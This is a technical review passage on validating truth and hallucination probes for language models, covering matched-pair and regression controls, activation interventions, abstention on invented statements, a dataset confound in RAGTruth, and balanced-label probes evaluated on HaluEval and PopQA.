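A researcher can test a probe on matched pairs, each made of a true statement and a false one that have the same subject and length and that raters find equally plausible. To people who know nothing about Osorno, "Osorno is in Chile" and "Osorno is in Peru" may seem equally likely. If the probe ranks the true statement higher in most such pairs, then subject, length and plausibility to people cannot explain its success. The model may still associate Osorno more strongly with Chile than with Peru, so the statements should also be matched on the model's associations where possible.

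**Regression on log probability.** This method estimates how much of the score each property accounts for:

score = b₀ + b₁ × truth + b₂ × log probability + error

A positive b₁ means that true statements score higher than false ones of equal text probability. The estimate is imprecise when truth and text probability are strongly correlated. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.95 for Spanish translations, at which a researcher needs about ten times as many statements for the same precision as when the two are uncorrelated. Log probability only partly measures plausibility, so b₁ may include some plausibility that log probability misses. Adding human plausibility ratings to the formula reduces this problem.

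A researcher can train a probe on plausibility alone by having it separate surprising truths from unsurprising ones, so that truth never varies in its training data. If this probe does as well as the truth probe on an ordinary test set, the truth probe's score there is no evidence that it tracks truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* comes close to this control with its classifier for claims that people once believed. Scores on statements where truth and plausibility conflict are better evidence than the angle between the two probes' directions.

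**Interventions.** Shifting activations along a probe's direction tests whether the model uses that direction. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this just before the answer in sentences such as "The city of Riga is located in". They shifted the activation forwards and backwards and measured the change in the log probability of the right answer and of random tokens of the same length. The effect specific to the right answer is

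(right forwards − right backwards) − (random forwards − random backwards)

At the stronger of two settings, this effect, measured in units of the leftover variation, was 0.16 for a difference-of-means direction, 0.41 for the method of Bürger and colleagues, and 0.44 for Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own method. The last two are too close to call the new method a clear improvement. These are absolute sizes, so they show that a direction affects the answer but not that moving "forwards" along it means "more true". A plausibility direction could also pass this test, because "Latvia" is a far more plausible ending than random tokens. Comparing "Latvia" with "Lithuania" would be a harder test.

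These controls only rule out alternatives that someone has thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests that set truth against text probability, obedience and the private belief of a character, such as Nora, who "believes 7 × 6 = 13". On Gemma 4 31B, a probe based on the question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three. But its AUC was only 0.17 for ranking honest answers above those of characters such as flat-earthers when both followed the same role prompt. The probe that von Klinski and colleagues had trained on conflicts between truth and obedience had an AUC above 0.90 on these answers in all three models they tested.

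### Abstaining on unknown statements

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad combined earlier proposals into five criteria for a valid probe.

| Criterion | What a valid probe should do |
|---|---|
| Correlation | Classify new statements of the kind it was trained on |
| Generalisation | Classify statements about other subjects |
| Selectivity | Abstain on statements that are neither true nor false for the model |
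| Manipulation | Provide a direction that changes the model's output predictably |
| Locality | Change the relevant answers and leave unrelated words mostly alone |

Earlier work neglected selectivity more often than the other criteria, because probes with only two outputs cannot abstain. To test selectivity, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They generated the names with a program that imitated letter sequences in real names, then removed any they found in a database or through a Google search. Their three datasets covered cities, medicines and word meanings.

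The study used conformal prediction to let two-way probes abstain. This method uses a probe's scores on a separate set of statements to set cut-offs, chosen so that the labels they allow include the right one at least 90% of the time. The probe abstains if the cut-offs allow no label or more than one.

The sAwMIL method classifies statements as true, false or neither. It first uses every token in a statement to learn which ones are most informative. It then trains a linear classifier on the most informative tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia".

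The table shows how well probes trained on one dataset classified statements from the other two, averaged over 16 models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect classification and 0 is guessing. Each range spans the results for the three training datasets.

| Method | Given the last token | Given every token |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.21–0.43 | 0.02–0.04 |
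| Method of Bürger and colleagues | 0.36–0.62 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Ordinary three-way linear classifier | 0.61–0.77 | 0.24–0.40 |
| sAwMIL, without the statements it abstained on | 0.82–0.88 | 0.82–0.88 |

The two-way probes often confidently labelled statements about invented things true or false. But the comparison favours the three-way methods, because they were trained on such statements. It also favours sAwMIL, because leaving out abstentions removes hard cases. Over all statements, sAwMIL scored 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81, against 0.61, 0.74 and 0.77 for the ordinary three-way classifier on the last token. Its clearest advantage is therefore in text where nobody has marked the end of the claim.

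The invented names create another problem, because a probe could learn to detect unfamiliar names and answer "neither" whenever one appears. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements are a stand-in for missing knowledge and need further validation. Real facts that the model has not learned would be a better test.

Even a probe that meets all five criteria could be tracking plausibility. The false statements in these datasets came from random substitutions, such as "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador". A probe that sorted statements into plausible, implausible and unknown could classify most of them correctly.

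### A dataset that gives the answer away

A probe can also score well on a test set by reading a property unrelated to truth or plausibility. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found an example in a widely used collection of hallucinations. Here, a hallucination is a claim that the source text given to the model does not support, whether or not the claim is true.

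The collection comes from *RAGTruth* (2024), which marks hallucinated words in language models' responses. Its three tasks are answering questions, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues examined ReDeEP, a detector that compares how much a model draws on the source text with how much it adds from memory. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B.

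| Task | Responses with hallucinations | AUC of ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a business | 86% | 0.40 |
| Answering questions | 52% | 0.64 |
| Summarising news | 46% | 0.58 |
| All three together | – | 0.73 |

The overall AUC is higher than the AUC for any single task. This can happen if a detector gives higher scores to business descriptions in general, since those usually contain hallucinations. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, and it had an AUC of 0.71.

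The published figures imply that business descriptions made up about 54% of the hallucinated responses in the test data and 12% of the others, which gives

0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.71

The rule also narrowly beat Azaria and Mitchell's method, which scored 0.70. Detectors that use activations could easily pick up the same cue. A linear probe identified the business task perfectly from the last token, perhaps because that task's prompts contain data in a distinctive format.

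Some signal remained within each task, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.69. But it transferred poorly to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, where detectors trained or tuned on the original collection scored only 0.48 to 0.55. Part of the drop could come from different labelling, because humans labelled the original collection and a language model judged the SQuAD answers.

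Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, and testing it on a dataset that wasn't used to train or tune it. They also recommend checking whether it handles negation and can locate the wrong part of an answer. The simple rules are especially useful when testing for plausibility, because they show how high a detector can score without any information about individual claims.

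### Balanced labels and unseen questions

The probes of Bhandari and colleagues do transfer to new datasets, to a modest degree. They predict whether an added "True" or "False" fits the answer, and their training data contain the four combinations in equal numbers:

| | "True" added | "False" added |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | match | mismatch |
| Wrong answer | mismatch | match |

The researchers sampled 32 answers to each of 20,000 trivia questions for training. They tested the probes on HaluEval and PopQA without retraining. The table compares their small neural network with an ordinary one, which predicts correctness directly from the end of the answer, and with a linear probe trained on the balanced labels. All figures are AUCs.

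| Model and questions | Balanced labels, neural network | Ordinary labels, neural network | Balanced labels, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it, HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-2b-it, PopQA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

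The balanced labels raised the score in five of the six cases, by 0.02 to 0.11. All the scores are above chance but too low to detect errors reliably.

Even after balancing, a probe can predict a match without reading correctness, by combining the answer's length with the added word. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. Neither the length nor the word predicts a match alone, but a probe that predicts a match for "short and True" or "long and False", and a mismatch otherwise, will be right 70% of the time. A neural network can learn this rule, but a linear probe with access only to the length and the word cannot, so the linear scores, though lower, are cleaner evidence of a correctness signal in the model. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may still be using such combinations.

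Another weakness of the PopQA scores is that they partly reflect how the probe treats requests for clarification. About 16% of Qwen's responses and 22% of Llama's were such requests, for example about which of several people with the same name a question referred to. The automatic labels counted them as wrong answers.

Bhandari and colleagues did not test plausible wrong answers separately from implausible ones, though many of the models' wrong answers were probably plausible. They also did not identify surprising correct answers. An AUC of 0.74 could therefore reflect moderate success on all kinds of answers, or good results on far-fetched answers and failure on believable ones.

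Their data could help settle this. Raters could judge how plausible the sampled answers are, and the share of correct answers among the 32 would indicate whether the model has learned the fact. The existing probes could then score all four groups without retraining.
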